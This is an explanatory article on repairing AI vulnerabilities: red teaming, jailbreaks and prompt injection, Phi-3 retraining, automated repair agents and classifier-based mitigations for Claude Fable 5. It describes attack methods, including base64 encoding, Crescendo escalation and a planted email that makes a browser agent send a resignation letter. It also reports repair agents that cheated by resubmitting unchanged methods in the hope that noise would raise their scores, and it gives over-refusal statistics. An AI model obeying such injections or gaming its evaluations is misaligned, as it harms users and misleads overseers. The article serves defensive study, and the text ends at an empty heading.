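# Fixing vulnerabilities found in AI systems and protecting model integrity

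## AI vulnerabilities, ordinary bug fixes and model integrity

An AI vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone steal, alter or disable an AI system, or make it act against the intentions of its developers or operators. Remediation means removing the weakness or, when nobody can remove it, reducing the harm it can do. Reducing the harm without removing the weakness is called mitigation. Software companies have spent about forty years working out how to report and repair flaws in ordinary programs. Their methods work well on some parts of an AI system but badly on others, and the model itself is the hardest part to fix because no programmer wrote its behaviour in code.

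### The layers of a deployed system

A large language model is a program that generates text using patterns it has learned from a very large body of writing. Companies almost always wrap the model in several layers before offering it to the public, and different people control different layers.

| Layer | What it is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that determine how the model behaves | The developer that trained the model; with an open-weight model, anyone who downloads a copy can change that copy |
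| Safety classifiers | Smaller models that check requests or answers and block those they judge harmful | The company that hosts the model; an operator can add its own |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message | The operator, meaning the company whose product it is |
| Connected tools | Databases, email accounts, web browsers and other programs that the model can use | The operator, and often the user, who can connect or disconnect an account |
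| Serving software | Ordinary code that receives requests, runs the model and returns answers | The host, and the maintainers of the software libraries it relies on |
| Stored files | The weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which turns text into numbers), as files on a disk | Anyone with write access to the storage, including an intruder who obtains it |

If a bank builds a customer assistant on a model rented from a developer, its staff can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon or cut off the assistant's access to the accounts database. They usually cannot change the model's weights, so if the flaw is there, they have to wait for the developer to fix it or find a workaround.

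### Red teaming and the two common attacks

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its flaws before others do. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computer systems in the 1980s. Majumdar and colleagues object that AI red teams now concentrate on the model alone, although many failures arise from how a model interacts with its users and the software around it. They want teams to examine the whole system as well, from the first proposal to retirement. Because they consider red teaming without follow-up a performance, they also want a fixed procedure after each test, in which the organisation tracks each finding, ranks it by risk,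 mitigates it and checks that the fix has not caused new problems.

Many of the vulnerabilities that AI red teams find are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests (attacks that customers commission on their own software), describes a mild case in its *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025). An educational software firm had built an AI tutor with filters and instructions to keep its answers suitable for the students' age. Cobalt's testers worded their prompts so that the tutor discussed human reproduction anyway.

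Cobalt classifies this case as prompt injection, a label that many security firms apply to any manipulative prompt. In the narrower sense, prompt injection means instructions hidden in content that a model reads, which it then follows against its user's interest. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page of soup recipes where the page's owner has added white text on a white background telling AI tools to praise one brand of stock cube. The injection has worked if the summary praises that brand. The user is the victim and doesn't know that anything happened, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

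### How an ordinary bug gets repaired

SQL injection, an old and common flaw in websites, shows how developers fix ordinary software. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. If a search page pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a search term can read other customers' records.

When a report of this arrives, an engineer first reproduces the attack by typing the same fragment into a test copy of the site and checking that the records appear. The engineer then traces the visitor's text through the code to the line that builds the command, and rewrites that line so that the database treats anything a visitor types as data, not as a command. Next, the engineer runs regression tests to check that searches and logins still work, and adds the attack to those tests so that they will catch the bug if it returns.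 The vendor releases the new version, customers install it, and someone repeats the original attack on the updated site to confirm that it fails. That failure is strong evidence that the fix works, because the engineer knows that the attack fails because the faulty line is gone, which also stops every other attack that depended on it.

CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public catalogue of known flaws, each with its own number. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2021 in Log4j, a piece of logging software used inside many products. An entry describes the flaw and lists the affected products and versions, but does not fix it. A vendor, a security researcher and a hospital's IT department can use the number to be sure they mean the same flaw, and the hospital can look up whether it runs an affected version.

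The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs an account or a click from a victim, and how much damage follows. A score of 7 or more counts as high and 9 or more as critical; the Log4j flaw scored 10. Security teams always have more flaws than they have time to patch, so they use the scores, together with what they know of their own systems, to decide what to patch first. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 high- and critical-severity entries from notable organisations in June 2026 and around 2,500 in July. The July figure is about five times the monthly record from before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. CVSS was made for flaws in code, and AI developers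 have begun to write separate severity scales for jailbreaks.

### Flaws that come from data

The search page could be repaired because there was a line of code to rewrite. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argue in *Securing AI*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that machine-learning models seldom have such a line. Data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes a model's behaviour, so there is rarely a simple, local error to correct.

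Most of the same steps change for the AI tutor. The engineer can reproduce the jailbreak, though perhaps only in some attempts, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The engineer can't trace the fault to a particular line of code, only to the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that jointly produce every answer. The developer can train the model further on examples of good refusals, but the same weights serve all tasks, so the change can disturb unrelated behaviour. Even when the original prompt stops working, a reworded version may still get through, so the engineer has learned little about how the model will respond to the next one.

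Lohn and Hoffman support the argument with figures from image recognition, where attackers fool a classifier by adding faint noise to a picture. The winning entry in a competition to fix this weakness needed additional training on over a billion images. Its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, and the same kind of alteration still fooled it more than half the time. Retraining can also be too expensive. OpenAI found a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 but did not retrain the model because another training run would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. Fixing one weakness can also worsen another. A defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in a picture may help them make a tank appear where there is none.

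Lohn and Hoffman conclude from this that mitigations should take priority over patches, the reverse of the usual order, and that the organisations that use AI systems will have to do more of the work. They do not claim that ordinary software is always easy to fix. The Spectre and Meltdown flaws of 2018 were in computer chips, and the repairs came late and slowed machines down.

In March 2022 they judged attacks on machine learning to be brittle and of little practical use, a claim that has not held up well. Their example was a painted pattern meant to hide a missile launcher, which has to fool the detector in every frame and from every angle. But a jailbreak is just text that anyone can paste, and a failed attempt usually takes the attacker a few seconds.

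### Learned behaviour and the software around it

Products built on language models also contain ordinary code, with the same kinds of bugs as other software. In Cobalt's 2024 tests of AI applications, the most common finding was SQL injection, at 19.4% of the total, compared with 11.5% for prompt injection. Stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code on a web page that later runs in other visitors' browsers, made up another 9.7%. Engineers can reproduce SQL injection and cross-site scripting bugs, fix them and confirm the fixes without considering the model.

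Some flaws involve both the model and the ordinary code around it. Cobalt's testers often find insecure output handling (14.5% in the same tests), where a developer passes the model's text to another program without checking it. The model may produce dangerous text because of something it learned or read, but the fix is to add a check in ordinary code.

Changing another layer of an AI system can prevent most of the harm from a flaw in the model's learned behaviour. In one of Cobalt's cases, testers used prompt injection on a financial technology firm's fraud-detection model, which could read transactions and user records. The model revealed pieces of customers' personal data and part of the database's structure. The fix limited the model to the data fields it needed and controlled the kinds of information it could output, without changing its weights. In another case, a tool for analysing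 financial data refused direct requests for restricted material, but a tester obtained the material by leading the model through intermediate steps. Cobalt recommended narrower permissions and stricter isolation. A patient tester could presumably still get either model to misbehave, but the model would have less to disclose or act on.

### Model integrity

Security specialists classify the harm an attack can do as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read something. It was lost when the fraud-detection model gave out customers' data, and it would also be lost if someone stole the model's weights. Availability means that the system works when people need it. Cobalt's testers showed that sending a fraud-detection application too many demanding queries could cause long delays or loss of service for legitimate users. The fix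 was to limit the rate of requests.

An AI system has model integrity when it runs the approved model, unaltered and under approved settings. The fraud detector would lose it if an intruder replaced the weights file with a version that lets certain transfers through, or if an employee rewrote the system prompt without approval. The system may still respond quickly and keep its data confidential, which makes the loss hard to notice. A jailbreak does not break model integrity, because it exploits a flaw in the approved model running under its approved settings.

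The standard way to check a file is to compute its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its contents that changes if the file changes even slightly. As Lohn and Hoffman describe, software vendors publish a hash with each patch so that customers can detect tampering before they install it. The same check works on a file of model weights, but a matching hash shows only that the file is the one somebody approved. If the weights were already flawed when they were approved, the hash will still match. Settings stored outside the file, such as the system prompt or the list of connected tools, need their own records and checks. Lohn and Hoffman add that when a model adapts to each user, every customer runs a slightly different version, so the vendor has no single hash to publish, and nobody can easily tell which versions are vulnerable or whether a fix has reached them all.

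### How many findings get fixed

The best available numbers on repair come from Cobalt, which has a commercial interest in them because it sells the tests and recommends more testing. Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Customers had fixed 38% of the findings that testers rated high-risk in applications built on AI and language models, the lowest rate of any category. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) gives the figure as 38.4%, compared with 77.3% for APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. The year before, the rates were 21% for AI applications and 69% for serious findings across all tests, according to the *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm that analyses Cobalt's data and publishes the results jointly with it.

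The size of the gap depends on the comparison. Cobalt also advertises that the typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings, but this is a median that counts each organisation once, however many findings it has. Wade Baker, Cyentia's co-founder, says in Cobalt's *The State of Pentesting Report* (2026) that the rate drops to about half when he pools all the high-risk findings. However, the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) gives 52% as the rate for findings of every severity. If Baker's description is right, AI applications trail software in general by about 14 percentage points, and the 39-point gap with APIs makes the rest of the industry look better than it is.

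Cobalt counts vulnerabilities by type of application, so the 38% figure also covers any SQL injection or other ordinary bug that testers rated high-risk. It therefore doesn't measure how often people repair learned behaviour, and the rate for flaws in the model alone could well be lower.

In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollman attributes the low fix rate to flaws within the models, which customers often cannot fix directly. CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026) reports a different explanation from Adrian Furtuna, who runs the testing firm Pentest-Tools.com. He thinks developers are inexperienced with these flaws. They have a known routine for SQL injection but none yet for prompt injection, so they hesitate even when they can see that a finding is serious.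 The fix rate rose from 21% to 38% in one year, which suggests that he is at least partly right, since developers gain experience over time. Over the same year, the time to fix such a finding rose from 19 days to 36. Cobalt takes this as a sign that teams have finished the easy repairs and started on those that need a redesign, a retrained model or a vendor's cooperation.

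## Retraining a model after red teaming: Microsoft's Phi-3

The most direct way to repair a model's learned behaviour is to train the model further. Microsoft did this in 2024 with Phi-3, a family of small language models. Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion weights and can run on a smartphone, while Phi-3-small has 7 billion and Phi-3-medium 14 billion. Microsoft let anyone download the models and can't update copies on other people's computers, so it had good reason to finish its repairs before the release that April.

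Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe a "break-fix" cycle with five stages:

1. The training team gathers examples of harmful requests and suitable answers.
2. It trains the model on them.
3. It runs automated tests of safety and general quality, and picks the most promising versions.
4. A separate red team attacks those versions.
5. The training team uses the test results and the red team's reports to decide which weaknesses need new examples, and the cycle starts again.

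### What the red team tried

The red team imitated a low-skilled user, who asks directly for harmful content, and an intermediate one, who tries to get past the safeguards. The intermediate user might paste in a jailbreak from the internet, or encode the request in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits that some models can still read. The testers tried both single prompts and longer conversations. They used GPT-4 to simulate the low-skilled user in the long conversations, and ran some of the intermediate ones by hand. One of their techniques, Crescendo, starts with innocent questions and gradually works up to the harmful one.

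The attacks covered phishing and cybersecurity, bias, hate speech, sexual content, violence and current events. Haider and colleagues report these categories but not the individual findings, so outsiders can't trace how a particular jailbreak was found and fixed.

### How findings became training data

The training team built its own datasets to address the risks that the red team reported, and used each in whichever of two training methods worked better. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each request comes with a better and a worse answer, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. If a tester had got the model to write a phishing email, a DPO example might pair that request with a refusal as the better answer and the email as the worse one.

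The team also used GPT-4 to write new answers for public safety datasets. The team mixed all the safety examples with the ordinary data used to make the model helpful. After training, the team tested every saved version for safety and general quality before choosing which to send to the red team.

According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), the red team examined Phi-3-mini repeatedly, and the larger models went through the same process with the same datasets and slightly more examples. Haider and colleagues mention "multiple" and "several" rounds, but neither the exact number nor the gain from each round is public.

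### Harmful output and usefulness

Haider and colleagues compared the models before and after the cycle on prompts that the red team had used, and found that harmful content fell by 75% on average. The percentages were high both before and after because the testers had written the prompts to provoke harmful answers, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use. The 75% figure also probably overstates the improvement. The red team's findings shaped the training data, so a test on the red team's prompts mostly measures resistance to attacks that Microsoft already knew about.

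There is no such comparison for usefulness. The team monitored several measures of quality during training to make sure they did not fall, but published no scores from before the cycle. The closest evidence comes from XSTest, a public set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous. A good model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
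|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (Microsoft's earlier model) | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B (Google) | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Phi-2 is a different model, so its results don't show how Phi-3 behaved before the repairs, but Phi-3-small refused 66 of the 250 harmless prompts and Phi-2 refused one. Haider and colleagues describe this as a known trade-off, in which models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. The trade-off varies between models. Llama 3 refused slightly more of the harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium and only a fifth as many of the harmless ones, a bigger advantage than the paper's phrase "slightly outperforms" suggests.

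Some attacks still worked after the cycle. In August 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3.5-MoE, a multilingual successor, and its red team tested the model in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The model usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks, but when testers drew it into role-play over several turns, it produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages.

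Not every improvement carried over to the next generation, Phi-4. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) gives results on Microsoft's automated safety tests, in which a judge model rates the harm in each answer from 0 to 7. In the test where models had to continue harmful text, 3.6% of Phi-4's answers scored 3 or more, while no Phi-3 model had exceeded 1.0%. Phi-4 did better in the jailbreak test, where 7.3% of its answers scored 1 or more, compared with between 10.7% and 12.3% for the three Phi-3 models.

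### Why retraining has side effects

A developer cannot confine retraining to the faulty behaviour, because the same weights serve every task. Training adjusts those weights to reduce a loss, a number that is larger the less likely the model is to give the answers in the training examples. A team that mixes repair examples with ordinary ones is in effect minimising a weighted sum of two losses:

L(θ) = (1 − λ) · Lₒ(θ) + λ · Lₙ(θ)

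Here θ stands for all the model's weights, Lₒ is the loss on old data (examples of skills the model should keep), and Lₙ is the loss on the new repair examples. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the repair examples count. The model learns nothing from them if λ is 0, and nothing in the training protects the old skills if λ is 1. In between, training can damage old skills when the gain on the new examples outweighs the damage. A skill that appears in neither dataset is unprotected at any value of λ.

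Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) found in *A3* that the right value differs from one model to another. They built an AI agent that repairs safety failures by fine-tuning. The agent starts from a single example of bad behaviour, generates many variations on it, and searches for the best mix of harmful, harmless and general training examples. Its targets were a failure rate below 5%, a loss of at most 1% on tests of general ability, and as few false positives (harmless requests that the model refuses or treats too defensively) as possible.

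On Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, the agent cut the rate of sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) from 68% to 42% on an outside test. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, barely changed. When Zhang and colleagues applied the settings they had tuned for Qwen to Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar size, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%, a loss researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To avoid this, the agent gave 85% of Llama's training budget to old data. That left only 15% for the repair, and the sycophancy rate fell by little more than 2%.

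Old data does not prevent needless refusals if it contains few harmless requests that look suspicious. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains that when safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, the model learns to associate refusal with features of those requests, including harmless features. If many of the harmful examples are questions from people who claim to be writing a novel, for example, the model may start refusing real novelists. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by generating a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, so that the model had to learn the difference.

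A repair can also stop one form of an attack but miss another. It is hard to predict how far safety training will generalize. Microsoft gave Phi-3.5 its safety training only in English, yet refusals carried over well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Microsoft's red team also tested another model, which accepts both text and images. That model usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when similar requests appeared as writing in an image.

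Later training can unintentionally undo a repair. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety training of two models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. This particularly affects open-weight models such as Phi-3, because other companies fine-tune them for their own products. Haider and colleagues tell those companies to test for safety again and consider adding safety classifiers.

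Better training methods may reduce these side effects, but none has yet removed them all. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal on three models. No method produced refusal that met all three of their goals, which were to avoid depending on a few fragile parts of the network, to work without reducing the model's general ability, and to be easy to correct later with small edits.

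### Confirming that a repair worked

Suppose a developer retrains a model and then makes 300 independent attempts at the old attack, all of which fail. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the attack's success rate is no higher than about 1%. The usual shortcut for finding this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.

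A 1% failure rate gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. With 500 independent tries, the attacker has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). More tests lower the possible failure rate, but the number needed grows quickly.

| Tests with no failure | Highest failure rate the tests allow (95% confidence) | Attacker's chance of success in 500 tries at that rate |
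|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 99.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

An automated tool can send 30,000 prompts, but most teams could not run 30,000 conversations like the ones Microsoft's testers ran by hand.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what attackers will do, and they rarely are. Sending one prompt 300 times shows how the model responds to that prompt, but almost nothing about how it responds to a reworded version. Real attackers also learn from their failures. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% for most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

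Developers also have to decide what counts as a failure. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares two automated judges on the same fine-tuned models, one that checks for harmful content and one that checks for compliance. The models complied more often than they produced harmful content, because some answers were safe without being refusals. A developer who counts refusals may therefore conclude that a repair failed when one who counts harmful answers would consider it a success.

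### Microsoft's lessons from 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned. Bullwinkel and Minnich had both worked on the Phi-3 tests. In the team's experience, harmful answers are harder to reproduce and explain than ordinary security flaws. They are also harder to rate, because people can disagree about how harmful an answer is.

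Bullwinkel and colleagues still recommend break-fix cycles, even though they don't expect the cycles to end with a secure model. They cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Training can make that prompt harder to find. The practical aim, as in the rest of computer security, is to make an attack take more effort than it is worth.

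Phi-3's 75% reduction looks reasonable by this standard. If every try has the same chance of success, cutting that chance by three quarters means an attacker needs four times as many tries on average. This would deter someone who has to write each prompt by hand, but probably not someone with a program that sends thousands. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that jailbreaking most models is still cheap. They also warn that a mitigation can introduce new risks, so they think continuous attack and defence may work better than a single round of red teaming.

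### Retraining the ChatGPT Atlas browser agent

OpenAI has since automated much of the cycle for ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can click and type. The main danger is prompt injection, because anyone could have written the web pages and emails the agent reads. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to look for such attacks. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator tests it on the browser agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model then uses that record to improve the injection and tries again. OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers because they don't see the agent's reasoning.

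In one demonstration, the attacking model put an email with hidden instructions in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead.

After OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections, the company trained the agent to ignore them and strengthened other safeguards. By December 2025 it had given the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI could update every user's model because it hosts the model, whereas people who had downloaded an old copy of Phi-3 would have to replace it themselves.

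OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the retraining, so nobody outside the company can judge how much it helped. The company expects attackers to adapt and considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It still advises people to use the agent without logging in to websites where possible, and to check carefully before they let it send an email or buy something.

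### AI agents that repair other models

The strongest recent evidence for retraining comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair small open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The study covered ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and sycophancy. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each on a single processor for about 30 minutes and shared the results.

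Chen and colleagues designed the scoring to catch narrow repairs and side effects. Each failure had three to five public tests. A repair's score on each test was the share it closed of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result, so an improvement from 60% to 90% would close three quarters of the gap. They combined the scores using a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test got zero overall. The jailbreak tests, for example, used a string of adversarial text, a role-play character and a rewording of the request, and a method had to work against all of them. When agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

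A repair also had to pass tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. A method was rejected only if the new model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the old model's, so a small loss of ability could pass. Damage to skills outside the three tests could also pass.

For each of the ten failures, the agents found a repair that also improved results on a test they had never seen. The repairs still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they generally held up in Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another over several turns. According to Anthropic, the repairs closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, so they mitigated the failures but did not fully eliminate any of them.

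The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers had made proposals for. But each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of so many noisy results inflates the score, and they do not treat this as a direct comparison. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise would raise its score.

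Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to a commercial repair, having Claude Sonnet 5 fix an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual safety training. Because fixing one failure can worsen another, the agent worked on all ten together, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them or increased needless refusals. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent's best version had closed 65% of the gap using around 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Both figures come from Petri, and the agent was optimising for Petri scores, so the comparison probably favours its version.

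This is much faster than a human team working through one red-team report at a time, but it depends on having good tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research can contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe. Its main concern is problems where success is hard to judge. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public tests, which avoids much of this difficulty but leaves out rare or new failures. They also did not check whether the repairs would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

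## Suspending access and adding a filter: Claude Fable 5

Retraining takes time, and a developer can't be sure how broadly the fix will apply. A company that hosts its own model can more quickly suspend access or add a filter that blocks harmful requests. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from every customer, then brought it back 19 days later with a new safety classifier.

### From release to suspension

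Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both products run on the same model, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

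The safeguards were therefore the main barrier between the public and the model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic doubled the staff working on them in the month before the launch. Its own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private firms then spent thousands of hours in total attacking them. By June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to comply with a wide range of harmful requests.

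Researchers at Amazon found a narrower way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic considered the finding minor because weaker models could do the same, and the dispute led it to propose a common scheme for rating jailbreaks.

After learning of Amazon's report, the US government issued an export-control directive on June 12 that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But the directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone to be sure of complying.

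The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) includes the log of a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 p.m. A minute later the script received an error message recommending Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Any product whose code requested Fable 5 by name would presumably have failed the same way until its developers switched models.

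Suspending access is the most complete mitigation, because nobody can exploit a flaw in a model they can't reach. The directive alone would have achieved less, because an American who knew Amazon's technique could have kept using it. But a suspension also takes the model away from everyone using it properly. Anthropic objected to recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak, and argued that the same standard would stop almost all new releases across the industry.

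With nationality checks, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans during the shutdown, although every user would have had to prove their nationality first. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks.

On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. During the suspension, Anthropic reviewed the finding with the government and Amazon, and trained a classifier to block the technique.

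### How a safety classifier works

A safety classifier runs alongside the main model and estimates how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful. If the estimate is high enough, the system stops the answer. Adding a classifier leaves the main model's weights unchanged, so it can't cause the forgetting that retraining sometimes causes. The host installs it on its own servers, so it applies to every user at once. It doesn't protect open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the classifier.

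OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one such system. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9 as a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or dangerous biology and chemistry. If it does, a slower model classifies any threat the answer might pose and blocks the answer if the risk is high. This saves computing power because most conversations never need the slower check.

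Sol and the mid-sized model, Terra, also have activation classifiers, which monitor the numbers inside the main model, rather than the text, as it computes an answer. If the pattern in these numbers suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a second check decides whether to block it. An attacker can disguise text by encoding it or putting it in a story, but the model still has to work out what the text means. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Leaderboard* that this often makes activation classifiers harder to evade than text filters.

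Checking both requests and answers can catch more than checking either alone. On a set of difficult biology cases, OpenAI's system detected 87.7% of the high-risk requests, 89.7% of the high-risk answers, and 94.8% overall. In cybersecurity, checking requests as well as answers raised the detection rate only from 79.8% to 80.6%. OpenAI included many borderline cases in these tests, so the percentages don't describe ordinary traffic.

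### Thresholds and the safety margin

A classifier typically produces a score, for example between 0 (surely harmless) and 1 (surely harmful), and the developer chooses a threshold above which the system blocks. If s is the score and t the threshold, two rates describe the result:

- detection rate = share of harmful requests with s ≥ t
- false-positive rate = share of harmless requests with s ≥ t

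Lowering t blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. To avoid that tradeoff, the developer needs a classifier that better separates the two groups.

This is difficult in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. A request to find the security holes in a program could come from its owner or from someone planning a break-in. Anthropic's classifiers block ambiguous requests like this one, as well as clearly harmful ones, such as a request to build a chain of exploits. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, a range Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

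A wide margin makes it harder to disguise a harmful request. For illustration, suppose a request for an attack tool scores 0.9, and a clever rewording lowers the score to 0.7. With a threshold of 0.8, the reworded request gets through. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier still blocks it, and the attacker needs a much better disguise. Anthropic relies on the same reasoning. In its view, a minor jailbreak unblocks only requests within the margin, which are unlikely to do harm. It classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

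To illustrate the drawback of the margin, suppose that a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that the developer can choose between two thresholds.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 99% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 2% |
| Harmful requests blocked | 95 | 99 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 5,000 | about 20,000 |
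| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The lower threshold blocks four additional harmful requests and about 15,000 additional harmless ones, or about 3,750 harmless requests for each harmful one. It is worth choosing only if missing one harmful request does more damage than blocking 3,750 harmless ones. That is plausible if the harmful requests could help someone attack a power grid, but not if they would produce a mildly offensive poem.

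At either threshold, most blocked requests are harmless because harmful requests are so rare. A single block is therefore weak evidence against a user. OpenAI looks at behaviour over time and may review, restrict or ban an account that, for example, keeps asking for help with scaled-up vulnerability research.

### Why blocked requests go to Opus 4.8

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic worries unrestricted access to the abilities of Mythos would help people carry out more advanced cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Opus 4.8 doesn't have those abilities, so it can answer many of the blocked requests without adding much danger.

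With the fallback, false positives do less harm, so a wide safety margin is easier to justify. A programmer whose harmless request is blocked gets a weaker answer instead of none. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6, which lets users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 also limits what the repair achieved against Amazon's technique. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and produce the same exploit, so someone who tries the technique now may get much the same help from Opus 4.8 after the classifier blocks Fable 5. The new classifier matters more if some variation of the technique would have given access to abilities that only Fable 5 has.

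### How well the new classifier works

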